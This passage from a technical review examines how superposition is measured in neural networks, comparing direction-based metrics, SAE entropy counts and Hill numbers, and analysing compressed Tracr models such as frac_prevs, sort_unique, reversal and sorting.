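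In the model with 160 features, each feature scored about 0.08. That was below Bal's cutoff of 0.1 for a represented feature, even though the directions were long. Bal suggested that this might be a separate regime of "diffuse sharing". Multiplying the score by the squared length, 1.40, gives 0.11, close to the 20/160 = 0.125 that each feature would get if the features shared the whole layer equally. So this looks like ordinary superposition with many features.

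Bal's advice to check each feature's length alongside its dimensionality is still sound. With the correct formula, a very short direction usually scores close to 0, but it scores 1 if it is perpendicular to all the others.

Scherlis and colleagues chose the word "capacity" because they think of dimensions as a limited resource that training divides among features. If each addition to a feature's capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before, the loss is lowest when capacity is spread over many features. If each addition reduces the loss by more than the one before, each feature should get a whole dimension or nothing. They analyzed a toy model with squared activations instead of ReLUs, where the outcome depends on the features' kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature divided by its squared variance (for features with mean zero). Sharing dimensions can reduce the loss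 only if the kurtosis is above 3. For a feature that is present with probability *p* and, when present, takes a random value spread evenly around zero, the kurtosis is 1.8/*p*, so the feature has to be absent more than 40% of the time. The exact threshold is specific to their model, but it suggests that a network whose features are present on most inputs may have little superposition even when it has fewer dimensions than features.

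### Overlap between directions

Another approach measures only the overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic activations for testing SAEs, uses the mean maximum absolute cosine similarity. This is the largest cosine similarity between each feature's direction and any other's, ignoring the sign, averaged over all features. It is 0 if all directions are perpendicular and 1 if every feature has another pointing in the same or opposite direction. In the pentagon, each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity is 0.81, with the two features on the far side, so the average is also 0.81.

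Two opposite features on one axis have a score of 1. By this metric they are more superposed than the pentagon, even though they have only 2 features per dimension and the pentagon has 2.5. The table adds two more cases. All directions in the table have length 1.

| Arrangement | Norm per width | Dimensionality of each feature | Mean maximum absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features, 2 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
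| Two opposite features, 1 dimension | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Five features in a pentagon, 2 dimensions | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.81 |
| SynthSAEBench, 16,384 features, 768 dimensions | 21.3 | about 0.05 | about 0.15 |

The last arrangement has by far the most features per dimension, but the lowest maximum cosine of the three arrangements with any overlap. A wide layer has so many nearly perpendicular directions that no two features need to overlap much. Thousands of small overlaps can still add up to a large total interference for a feature. Dimensionality takes all of these overlaps into account, while the maximum cosine reflects only the largest one.

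Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that for *M* random directions in *N* dimensions, the cosine metric grows roughly as √(ln *M* / *N*). At their width, multiplying the number of features by 100 would raise it only from about 0.15 to 0.18. They estimate that a billion features in a layer of about 2,000 dimensions would score about the same as their benchmark, despite having half a million features per dimension instead of 21. The metric usefully describes how strongly pairs of features interfere, which is what they needed it for, but it's a very poor way to count features.

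The cosine score also doesn't show whether a layer has too few dimensions for its features. If a layer with 768 dimensions represented only two features, in opposite directions, its cosine score would be 1. Dimensionality has the same limitation, since each of the two features would score 0.5 with 767 dimensions unused. Norm per width is the only metric in the table that compares the number of features with the layer's width.

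All of these metrics ignore the sign of the overlap, even though a ReLU removes negative errors and leaves positive ones. If we reverse two of the pentagon's directions so that all five fan out over 144 degrees, with 36 degrees between neighbors, every squared length and absolute cosine stays the same, so every score does too. But the new arrangement is much harder to read, because when one feature is present, its neighbors' readouts are +0.81, compared with at most +0.31 in the pentagon. The difference is visible in WᵀW, which keeps the signs.

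### What the metrics assume

These metrics all treat a feature as a single direction. If a layer represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, counting each day as a feature gives seven features in two dimensions, or 3.5 features per dimension. Counting the circle's two coordinates as the features instead gives 1 feature per dimension, although the activations are the same.

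Most of the metrics also assume that the features' values are on comparable scales. If French is at +1 and dogs at −1 on one axis, recording the dog feature on a scale from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1 changes its direction to −2 but leaves the activations the same. The norm per width still rises from 2 to 5, and the dimensionalities change from 0.5 each to 0.2 for French and 0.8 for dogs. This isn't a problem in the toy model, because all values come from the same distribution. In an algorithm, one variable might be a yes/no flag and another a count up to 100, so researchers have to rescale them first. The cosine metric doesn't depend on scale, so it gives a feature with almost no length the same weight as any other, and researchers have to decide beforehand which features the layer represents.

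The metrics require a complete list of features and their directions. Compiled models come with one because Tracr assigns each variable a place in the residual stream. If someone then compresses the stream with a matrix W, the columns of W are the new directions, as in the toy model. In a network trained to follow a planted circuit, researchers know the intended variables but have to estimate their directions, because training sets them.

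No complete list of true features exists for language models, and a partial list can be very misleading. Suppose researchers knew only 50 of the features in a layer of 768 dimensions and the directions were random. The known features would have an average dimensionality of about 0.94, or nearly a whole dimension each. If the layer represented 16,384 features, the correct figure would be about 0.045. Dimensionality computed from an incomplete list is only an upper bound, because including the missing features could only increase the denominator. A high value is therefore not evidence that a language model lacks superposition.

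## How is superposition measured when the features are unknown?

Without a list of features, researchers have to estimate one. Bereska and colleagues use an SAE and calculate an effective number of features from how evenly its latents share the layer's total activation, rather than from a count of the latents. They then compare this number with the layer's width.

### From latents to effective features

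The method needs a trained SAE for a layer of *N* neurons. Bereska and colleagues run many inputs through the network and the SAE, and record the activation of every latent on every input. The share of latent *i* is its total activation divided by the total activation of all latents:

pᵢ = Σₛ|zᵢₛ| / Σⱼ Σₛ|zⱼₛ|

Here zᵢₛ is the activation of latent *i* on input *s* (one token position in a language model). The shares sum to 1, so they have a Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is highest when all the shares are equal. The number of effective features is F = exp(H(p)), and the superposition ratio is ψ = F/N.

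For example, take a layer with two neurons and an SAE with four latents. If each latent has a share of 25%, the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39, so F = 4 and ψ = 2. With shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, F drops to 2.6 and ψ to 1.3. With shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, F is 1.8 and ψ is 0.9. Bereska and colleagues treat a ψ above 1 as superposition, so they would count none in the third case, even though the SAE still has four latents.

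A latent's share depends on how often and how strongly it fires. A latent that fires on 10% of inputs with an average activation of 1 has the same share as one that fires on 1% of inputs with an average activation of 10.

The reason for using activation comes from the SAE's training loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty equal to a constant λ times the sum of the latents' activations. Activating a latent therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Bereska and colleagues derive that a latent's activation is proportional to its contribution to the reconstruction, with a factor of 1/λ, but minimizing their loss gives a different formula. If a latent's direction has length 1, its activation is r − λ/2, where r is the projection onto that direction of the part of the activation vector that the other latents leave unexplained.

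Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes this shrinkage as a general problem with L1 penalties. It affects F because weak latents lose a larger fraction of their activation than strong ones. If two perpendicular features are equally common and have strengths of 1 and 0.2, a λ of 0.2 reduces their activations to 0.9 and 0.1. F then falls from 1.57 to 1.38, even though the SAE has found both directions exactly.

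### Validation on toy models

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The models differed in sparsity, from 0.001 to 0.999, and within each model, each feature was 30% less important than the one before it. When computed from the models' weights, both the entropy measure and the norm per width had correlations of 0.99 with superposition.

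For the second test, they used only the models' activations. They collected 10,000 activation vectors from each model, trained an SAE with 40 latents and an L1 penalty of 0.1, and calculated ψ from the latents. These values correlated at 0.94 with the values from the toy models' weights. The norm per width calculated from the SAE's weights ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, when it should have ranged from 1 to 4. They attribute this to the L1 penalty, which changes the size of the SAE's weights. Another problem with using the weights is that even latents that never fire have them.

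The entropy measure also worked for most of the other penalties, model sizes and dictionary sizes tested. It got worse when the penalty was as high as 10 and when the dictionary was either too small for the features or very large.

A correlation of 0.94 shows that ψ rises and falls with the reference values, but not that it equals them. A measure that always returned half the reference value would have a correlation of 1. The toy models were also an easy test in one respect, because all the features in a model were equally common, whereas in language some features are thousands of times as common as others.

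Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data for SynthSAEBench would be a harder test. Its base firing probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%, and many of its features are correlated or belong to hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog". But they recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on its 16,384 features, because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. F cannot exceed the number of latents, so ψ could be at most 4,096/768 = 5.3, although the data has 16,384/768 = 21.3 features per dimension. The number of latents also limits ψ for any language model whose SAE is too small.

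### Does a larger dictionary increase the count?

Bereska and colleagues worried that F might grow with the size of the dictionary. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on the sparse parity task from their dropout experiment, then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on them. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing throughout the range. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

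They attribute the growth at 0.01 to feature splitting, in which several latents divide up one feature. A latent for French might split into one for French news and one for French fiction. Splitting a latent with share *p* into two equally active halves multiplies F by 2ᵖ, so splitting a latent with a 25% share raises F by 19%. If every latent splits this way, F doubles. This doubling follows from what *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* calls the replication principle, which requires that pooling two equally diverse collections with no types in common doubles the diversity.

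The L1 penalty does not directly prevent splitting. Only one of the two French latents is active on any given text, so the total activation can stay the same. *Interpretability as Compression* warns that optimizing SAEs only for reconstruction and sparsity favors extremely wide dictionaries. The plateau at higher penalties is therefore not guaranteed, and it was observed on a very simple task, where there may be little to split.

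In a language model, a growing F could also mean that the SAE is recovering more real features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that larger dictionaries recover more features, starting with the most prevalent. A very small dictionary may merge features that often occur together, such as those for sidewalks and trees. So F may grow because features split, because the SAE recovers new ones, or because merged ones separate, and F alone can't distinguish between these causes.

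### Firing density

A latent's firing density is the share of inputs on which it is active. Researchers usually plot a histogram of the densities of all the latents in an SAE, with density on a logarithmic scale because it can vary by a factor of a million. Latents at either end of the histogram can distort a feature count.

Some latents are dead, meaning they never fire, and others almost never fire. Anthropic reported that in very wide SAEs, most latents formed a separate cluster with extremely low densities and no obvious meaning. In *Open source replication and commentary*, Neel Nanda found that about 60% of the latents in his SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. In one of Anthropic's SAEs, 4% were dead and 7% had ultra-low densities. Nanda thought the difference might come from how the two teams reset inactive latents during training. Anthropic later concluded that ultra-low-density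 latents probably result from a training failure in which the L1 penalty suppresses a latent before it learns a useful direction.

A raw count of active latents includes every latent that fires even once, so it depends on how many of these failures the SAE contains and how much text one runs through it. F gives these failures almost no weight. The two measures can differ greatly even in an ordinary SAE. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues found 21,000 active latents but an F of 5,600.

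Dense latents are at the high end, firing on more than 10% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these are training failures too in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the dense latents' directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of equally many non-dense latents, the dense ones reappeared. So dense latents seem to reflect something in the model. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a particular letter.

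Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs two of them to represent a value that varies in both directions along a line. These pairs can inflate F. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent two such values at right angles, with no interference, but an SAE might use four latents for them. If those latents had equal shares, ψ would be 2. Whether that is an error depends on whether the opposite ends of a line count as separate features, but the layer needs only two dimensions either way.

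### Three counts from one distribution

Dense latents can also make F much smaller, because they take such a large share of the activation. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species in a forest that has a few very common ones and many rare ones. One solution is the family of Hill numbers:

ᵠD = (Σᵢ pᵢᵠ)^(1/(1−q))

The order *q* determines how much common species dominate the count. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains that a Hill number of *u* means a forest is as diverse as one with *u* equally common species.

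The Hill number of order 0 counts every species with a nonzero share, so for an SAE it is the number of active latents. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit as *q* approaches 1 is exp(H(p)), so F is the Hill number of order 1. At order 2, the formula becomes 1/Σᵢpᵢ², the participation ratio. Guo and colleagues use this same formula to count represented features in toy models, but they calculate each feature's share from its squared length instead of its activation.

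The three counts agree when all shares are equal and can differ greatly when they aren't. The table compares 1,000 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens with the same 1,000 plus one dense latent that fires on half of all tokens. All latents have the same average activation when they fire.

| Latents | Order 0 (raw count) | Order 1 (F) | Order 2 (participation ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sparse latents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
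| 1,000 sparse latents and one dense latent | 1,001 | 189 | 9 |

The dense latent accounts for a third of the total activation and reduces F by more than 80%. In a layer with 200 neurons, ψ would fall from 5 to 0.94, so a single latent that tracked token position, for example, could hide the superposition of a thousand others. Bereska and colleagues say that adding a feature always increases the count, but this is true only if the new feature's share of the total activation is small enough.

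They also argue that only order 1 meets a set of natural requirements, such as that the entropies of independent sets of features add up. But at every order, the logarithm of a Hill number has this property, and equal shares give the highest count. Shannon entropy is special because of its connection to the length of a compressed message, so the case for F depends on whether that connection applies to neurons.

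### Why principal components can't show superposition

Because an SAE introduces so many complications, one might prefer principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Each direction has a share of the total variance, and one can calculate an effective number from these shares in the same way. However, a layer with *N* neurons has at most *N* perpendicular directions, so the result can never exceed *N*. The pentagon has two principal components, and a hundred features in the same plane would also have two.

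Bereska and colleagues tried a related analysis on the latents of an SAE, to detect ones that fire together and may be pieces of a single feature. They abandoned it because they thought the covariance matrix of the latents also had a rank of at most *N*, so it couldn't contain more than *N* independent patterns. That limit applies to anything calculated from the activations with a linear map, but the SAE's encoder includes a ReLU, which is nonlinear. If an SAE has one latent for each feature of the pentagon, and each input contains one feature or none, the covariance matrix of the latents has rank 5, although the activations have only two dimensions. The approach may therefore deserve another try.

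### Does a skewed distribution need fewer neurons?

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns how short messages can be. If someone repeatedly picks a latent at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, and sends its name, four latents with equal shares require two bits per name on average. With shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, a good code for long sequences of names needs only about 0.85 bits per name, because most of the names sent are the same. F is the number of equally likely names that would require that many bits per name.

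But features that a short message can describe may still need many neurons to avoid interference. Four features avoid all interference only if their directions are perpendicular, which takes four dimensions even if three of the features rarely occur and F is only 1.8. Skewed shares can make interference less harmful, because the layer can give the main feature its own dimension and let the rare ones share another. The features that share a dimension still interfere, so this is superposition with a ψ of 0.9.

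If one instead asks only whether some decoder could recover the features, F can be far too high. Shi and colleagues point out that a layer's width limits how many messages it can carry only if its neurons' values have limited precision. If each neuron takes values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01, it has 201 possible values, and two neurons can distinguish 40,401 messages. They could represent that many features if only one feature were ever present at a time.

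The number of features present at once strongly affects how many a layer can store, but F doesn't depend on it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many neurons a layer needs to store *m* features when up to *k* are present together. With a linear readout, a number proportional to *k*² ln *m* is enough, and they proved that it can't be much smaller. With a more powerful decoder, classical results from compressed sensing show that a number proportional to *k* ln(*m*/*k*) is enough.

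With a million features of equal share, F is a million. If the number present at once rises from one to ten, the first formula grows by a factor of 100 and the second by about 8, while F stays the same. Garg and colleagues require accurate readouts for every combination of *k* features, so a network that tolerates occasional errors may need fewer neurons. Still, neither formula contains the entropy of the shares.

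F is therefore better understood as a measure of how many latents a layer uses and how evenly it uses them. It can help compare layers, but there is no good reason to treat ψ = 1 as the exact point where superposition begins. This matters for the results on compressed Tracr models, which Bereska and colleagues interpret using that threshold.

### Correlated features and relative comparisons

Bereska and colleagues call F a proxy for a representation's complexity rather than a literal count of features. Besides feature splitting, they are concerned about correlated features. The entropy treats each latent's share as a separate contribution, so if two latents always fire together with the same strength, F counts them as two, even though the second adds no information. The features in their toy models were independent, so those models provide no evidence about how large this error is in practice.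 *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* notes that most research on superposition has the same limitation.

One remedy they suggest is to train a Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct the activations from small parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole. This encourages it to put general features in the small parts and more specific ones in the rest. Researchers could then count only the latents that become independent of each other as the dictionary grows, and treat those that stay coupled as parts of a single feature.

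Errors in the SAE also affect F. Latents with no role in the network's computation raise it, and features the SAE misses or merges lower it. An SAE can make these errors even when it reconstructs the activations accurately, as Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with random directions showed. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite reconstructing the activations poorly. The Matching Pursuit SAE improved its reconstruction by using the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

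For these reasons, Bereska and colleagues recommend using F mainly to compare networks under identical SAE settings. The dropout experiment fits this use because all its networks had the same task. Comparing a benchmark model with a language model is harder because, even under identical settings, splitting and missed features may affect the two models differently.

### Estimators without an SAE

Other recent estimators avoid SAEs but need a list of features. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a superposition index for networks that process graphs. It represents each known concept by a vector, either the average activation for that concept or the direction of a linear probe, and stacks the vectors in a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how far the vectors extend in different perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum and taking the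 exponential of the entropy of these shares gives the effective number of dimensions the concepts use. The index is the number of concepts divided by this effective number of dimensions.

For the pentagon, the index is 5/2 = 2.5, the same as the number of features per dimension. Unlike ψ, the index does not depend on the layer's width, so two opposite features have an index of 2 even in a layer with hundreds of unused dimensions. It can therefore detect features sharing dimensions in a wide layer, but not whether all of the layer's dimensions are in use.

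When there are few concepts, the version of the index that uses average activations is too high. It first subtracts the mean of all the concept vectors, which removes a dimension. Two perpendicular concepts of equal length then lie on a single line and have an index of 2, as if they shared a dimension, and five such concepts have an index of 1.25. The error is negligible with hundreds of concepts, but many benchmark models have only a handful of variables. The version that uses probe directions does not subtract the mean.

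*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) examines errors rather than directions in networks that have to compute 100 features with fewer than 100 neurons. Networks trained on the usual squared error learned half the features perfectly and did not learn the rest. Those trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, learned all 100 about equally well.

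The paper summarizes the difference with the coefficient of variation of the features' errors, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The coefficient is 0 if all the errors are equal, and 1 if half are 0 and the other half share the same nonzero value. A low value suggests superposition only if the errors are also small, because a network that had learned nothing could also have equal errors. In the networks trained on the fourth power, the errors were far below those of the solutions without superposition.

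Shi and colleagues' packing degree is the measure most directly connected to their definition of superposition. It is the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the layer's width. If the features for French and dogs share one dimension and are rare enough, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder. With a linear decoder, it is 0 if recovery requires explaining more than 50% of a feature's variance, because neither feature meets that threshold. Unlike ψ, the packing degree depends on an explicit choice of decoder and acceptable error. Researchers could calculate it for the planted algorithm's variables in a benchmark model, but in a language model they could calculate it only for features they had already identified.

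## How much superposition do compressed Tracr models contain?

Researchers can measure superposition in compressed Tracr models in two ways. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues used the compiler's list of the model's variables and their directions, and reported some superposition. In 2025, Bereska and colleagues trained an SAE on the compressed activations without using that list, and found essentially none.

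### How Tracr compiles a program

RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable has one value at each token position. Elementwise operations compute a new value from other values at the same position, as an MLP does. Select-aggregate operations move information between positions, as an attention head does. The "select" step marks which positions each position attends to, and the "aggregate" step averages a variable over the marked positions.

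The main example in Lindner and colleagues' paper is frac_prevs, a program that outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its first line sets is_x to 1 where the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages is_x over the selection. For the input "x a c x", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

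To compile a program, Tracr first works out the possible values of each variable, which are finite in number because the vocabulary and sequence length are limited. By default, it gives each variable a one-hot encoding, with one dimension for each possible value. A variable that the program needs to average, such as is_x, instead gets a single dimension that holds a number. Tracr then translates each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head from a library of hand-written blocks, assigns the blocks to layers and fills in the weights without any training.

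Tracr reserves a separate set of dimensions for each variable, perpendicular to those of every other variable. No block can overwrite another block's output, so Tracr can translate the operations one at a time. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also links the perpendicular layout to RASP's use of categorical variables and all-or-nothing attention. The drawback is a wide residual stream, because each variable keeps its dimensions in every layer, even those that never use it.

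The compiled frac_prevs model has 14 dimensions. Two hold is_x and the output, and the other 12 hold the input: the token, its position, and a few special values such as a constant 1. If each dimension counts as a feature, every feature has a dimensionality of 1 and no two directions overlap. There is no superposition because Tracr adds a dimension for every feature. The model has more dimensions than it needs, since is_x repeats the information in the dimension for the token "x", and the program doesn't use the distinction between "a", "b" and "c".

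### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues compressed the stream from *D* dimensions to a smaller number, *d*, with a single matrix. In the notation of the toy model, W has *d* rows and *D* columns. The compressed model multiplies by W when a layer writes a vector to the stream, and by Wᵀ when a layer reads from the stream, to get back to *D* numbers. So if a layer in the original model would receive the vector h, the same layer in the compressed model receives approximately WᵀWh. As before, WᵀW shows the interference between features. Unlike the toy model's readout, this one has no bias or ReLU, although the compiled layers that receive its output contain their own nonlinear functions.

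Every layer uses the same W, and all other weights stay frozen at their compiled values. Training adjusts W to minimize the sum of two losses:

L = L_out + L_layer, where L_layer = Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

The output loss, L_out, compares the final outputs of the compiled and compressed models, using squared error for numbers and cross-entropy for categories. In the layer loss, hᵢ is the output of layer *i* in the compiled model and ĥᵢ the output of the same layer in the compressed model. The layer loss is meant to make the compressed model follow the original algorithm, not just reproduce its answers.

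The released Tracr code does not include the compression, so Baker (2023) wrote a new version for *Inverse Tracr* and used it to halve the width of randomly generated programs. With the layer loss alone, the compressed models agreed with the originals only about 70% of the time, and some never agreed. Adding a cross-entropy loss on the outputs raised the average to 97.8%. Agreement had been low because W, when trained with the layer loss alone, discarded the dimensions that hold the program's output, as WᵀW showed. Those dimensions affect the final answer but not the computation in the layers. The features that survive compression therefore depend on the loss as well as the program.

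### Overlapping positions in frac_prevs

Lindner and colleagues could reduce frac_prevs from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting its performance. Below 6, the error rose.

In a model with 8 dimensions, W mostly gave separate dimensions to the features that the program needs most (the token "x", is_x and the output). It dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", and kept the position embeddings in overlapping directions. Principal component analysis gave a different result at the same width because it doesn't account for what the program uses.

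This resembles what Elhage and colleagues saw in toy models, where important features got their own dimensions and less important ones shared dimensions or were not represented. Lindner and colleagues explained the overlap between position embeddings in the same terms, noting that each is inactive most of the time and no two are ever active together.

They showed the overlaps in a plot of WᵀW and did not calculate the number of features per dimension, but the plot implies an upper limit. With three of the 14 features gone, at most 11 remained in 8 dimensions, or about 1.4 features per dimension. Even that figure is high, because it counts both is_x and the token "x", whose directions partly overlapped, as one might expect of two features that carry nearly the same information. Such an overlap saves space by removing a duplicate rather than by fitting in an additional feature.

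Some overlap may also be left over from training. Baker trained W on another of Lindner and colleagues' programs, sort_unique, at its full width, starting from the identity matrix plus noise. The best solution was the identity matrix, which has no overlap, but WᵀW was still noisy after training. Baker attributed the noise to sparse inputs, which leave most gradients at zero. So off-diagonal entries in WᵀW are good evidence of superposition only if they help the model keep features it would otherwise lose.

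### A changed encoding in sort_unique

The program sort_unique sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many numbers in the list are no larger than it, which gives its position in the sorted list. A second attention head then moves the number to that position. For the input "3 1 2", the new positions are third, first and second.

After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly. But when Lindner and colleagues compared its layer outputs with those of the compiled model, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.8 (identical outputs would give 1). They traced the difference to how the models store the target position. The compiled model uses a one-hot vector, with a dimension for each possible position, while the compressed model appeared to store the position as a number in one dimension.

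The model still seems to run much the same program, calculating a target position and moving each number to it. But the compiler's labels no longer describe the model correctly. A benchmark based on those labels would mark an interpretability method wrong for correctly finding a single direction for the target position. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are no longer an exact ground truth and call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler.

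The change also affects any measurement of superposition that relies on the labels. If W maps five possible positions onto one line, their columns in W are parallel. Counting each position as a feature gives five features in one dimension, which looks like heavy superposition, but counting the number as the feature gives only one, so there is no superposition. The same ambiguity arises with the days of the week on a circle, except that here the researchers began with a complete list of features, and compression made it out of date.

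High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a compressed model still follows its program. It can be almost uninformative for randomly generated programs, because Baker noticed that many of them give the same output for every input. Baker rejected compressed models whose accuracy was below 90% or whose loss was above 0.05. Layer similarity is a better check than accuracy, but it can't distinguish a harmless change of encoding from a different algorithm. An intervention could distinguish them, for example by replacing the target position in one input with the target position from another and checking whether the number moves to the new place. SIIT builds this kind of test into training.

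### Reversal and sorting

Bereska and colleagues compressed two other programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it. Sequences had at most five tokens, with the numbers 1 to 5 as the vocabulary. Lindner and colleagues also use the reversal program as an example in Tracr's documentation. The program computes the length of the sequence, subtracts each token's position from it to find the opposite position, and copies the token from there. Its compiled form has 45 dimensions.

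The compression followed the earlier recipe, except that each layer received ReLU(WᵀWx) instead of WᵀWx, which removed negative interference before it reached the layer. One-hot variables are never negative, so they lost nothing. For compressed models that had reached perfect accuracy, Bereska and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream after the final layer and calculated ψ, the number of effective features divided by the width. They did the same for same-task controls, transformers of matching architecture trained from scratch.

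| | Lindner and colleagues | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | frac_prevs, sort_unique | reversal, sorting |
| What each layer receives | WᵀWx | ReLU(WᵀWx) |
| Weights of the output and layer losses | equal | 0.01 and 1 |
| Training of W | 300,000 steps | up to 500 epochs, stopping at 100% accuracy |
| What they examined | WᵀW and layer outputs | SAE latents after the final layer |
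| Sign of superposition | overlapping position embeddings | none, ψ at most about 1 |

Reversal had about 12 effective features and sorting about 10, in both the compiled models and the controls. At the full 45 dimensions, ψ for reversal was about 0.3. As the stream got narrower, the number of effective features stayed about the same, so ψ rose, reaching 1 at about 12 dimensions. Below that width, ψ did not rise further because the number of effective features fell along with the width. Performance also got worse, and eventually the model failed completely. Sorting behaved the same way.

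Nobody has identified the features behind these counts. An SAE would give a count of ten if it found one equally active latent for each value of two five-valued variables, such as the input token and the output token. This explanation is only a guess, but it shows that a few one-hot variables could easily produce a count of this size.

The agreement with the controls suggests that the low counts come from the tasks and not from the way Tracr writes weights. By this one measure, a compressed Tracr model resembles a network trained normally on the same task, but only in that both have little or no superposition.

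### Are the features too dense?

Bereska and colleagues suggest that superposition fails in these models because the features are not sparse. They argue that operations on sequences need much the same activity on every input. This seems to contradict the account of frac_prevs, in which the position embeddings overlap because they are sparse.

The features are sparse if each value of a variable counts as a feature, but not if the variable itself does. Every position in a sequence has a token and a position number, so the variables are always present. But if the five tokens are equally common, each one is absent from 80% of positions. At that sparsity, Elhage and colleagues' toy model represented four of its five features in two dimensions. The SAE presumably finds values rather than variables, since a one-hot variable has a separate direction for each value. So the density of the variables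 doesn't explain why ψ stops at 1.

The values of one variable are also never present together, so they can share dimensions more easily than independent features can. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, the toy models stored anticorrelated features in opposite pairs, even though the features were present in about half of all inputs, which would normally be far too often for superposition.

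The same arrangement would work in a compressed Tracr model. A one-hot variable with five values could have its first two values at opposite ends of one axis, the next two at opposite ends of a second axis, and the fifth on a third axis. When the first value is present, the readouts are 1 for the first value, −1 for the second and 0 for the other three. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the layer receives exactly the original one-hot vector. Two such variables would fit into six dimensions without error, giving 10/6 ≈ 1.7 features per dimension. An SAE would need a separate latent for each end of an axis, so ψ would be above 1.

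The structure of the one-hot variables therefore allows superposition, but training did not produce it. Training may have ended too early, since it updated W for at most 500 epochs and stopped as soon as the model reached 100% accuracy. A wide model can reach that accuracy without superposition, while a narrow one needs a more complex arrangement that training may not have found.

Another possible obstacle is the frozen attention weights. By default, Tracr multiplies all attention scores by 100, so that a head divides its attention almost equally among the selected tokens and gives almost none to the rest. This also multiplies any interference in the scores. In the reversal program, one head measures the sequence length by attending equally to every token and to a marker at the start. With five tokens, the marker gets one sixth of the attention. If interference raises one token's score by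 just 0.05, the multiplied score rises by 5, and that token gets e⁵, or about 150, times as much attention as each of the others. That is about 97% of the total, which makes the length estimate useless. A head that selects a single token is much more robust, because the gap between the right token's multiplied score and the others is 100.

A network that learned its own attention weights could avoid this problem. The controls did learn theirs, and they had no more effective features than the compiled models, which counts somewhat against the explanation. But under ordinary training, a network with enough dimensions doesn't need superposition, so a real test would require controls with fewer than 12 dimensions for reversal, or fewer than 10 for sorting.

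A compressed model might also avoid superposition by changing its encoding, as sort_unique apparently did. If the model replaces five one-hot values with one number, it needs fewer dimensions and there are fewer features for the SAE to find. Bereska and colleagues selected their models by accuracy, which would not reveal this change.

A larger vocabulary would test the sparsity explanation. With 100 equally common tokens, each token would be absent from 99% of positions. If density prevents superposition, ψ should then rise above 1 before performance fails. With only five tokens, it is hard to tell whether algorithmic tasks in general produce little superposition or whether these two tasks were just very small.

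### Can both results be right?

The results for frac_prevs and for reversal and sorting do not conflict, because they concern different programs and different quantities. Two features can share a dimension while the layer as a whole has fewer effective features than dimensions. In frac_prevs, the constant 1 is active at every token and each position embedding is active at only a few, so the constant would have a much larger share of the activation if both kept their original strength. Uneven shares lower the number of effective features, so the 8-dimensional model could well have a ψ below 1 despite its overlapping positions. A next step would be to calculate ψ for frac_prevs and to look for overlaps in WᵀW for reversal and sorting.

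The programs also differ in how much information about the tokens they have to keep. To compute its fraction, frac_prevs only has to keep whether each token is "x", whereas reversal and sorting have to keep every token's value to output it exactly. Because reversal and sorting both rearrange a list, they are a narrow basis for a conclusion about algorithmic tasks.

Bereska and colleagues usually advise against reading their counts as absolute numbers, but they tentatively do so here because the number of effective features, F, tracked the width so closely and performance fell once the two were equal. This is decent evidence that F reflects a real limit on what these models could do after this training, but it does not show that superposition begins at that limit.

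The size of the SAEs probably did not cause the low counts, since they all had 100 latents, far more than the 12 effective features they found. However, 100 latents is about twice the width of a 45-dimensional stream and eight times the width of a 12-dimensional one. Relatively larger dictionaries can split features, so the results for narrow and wide models are not quite comparable.

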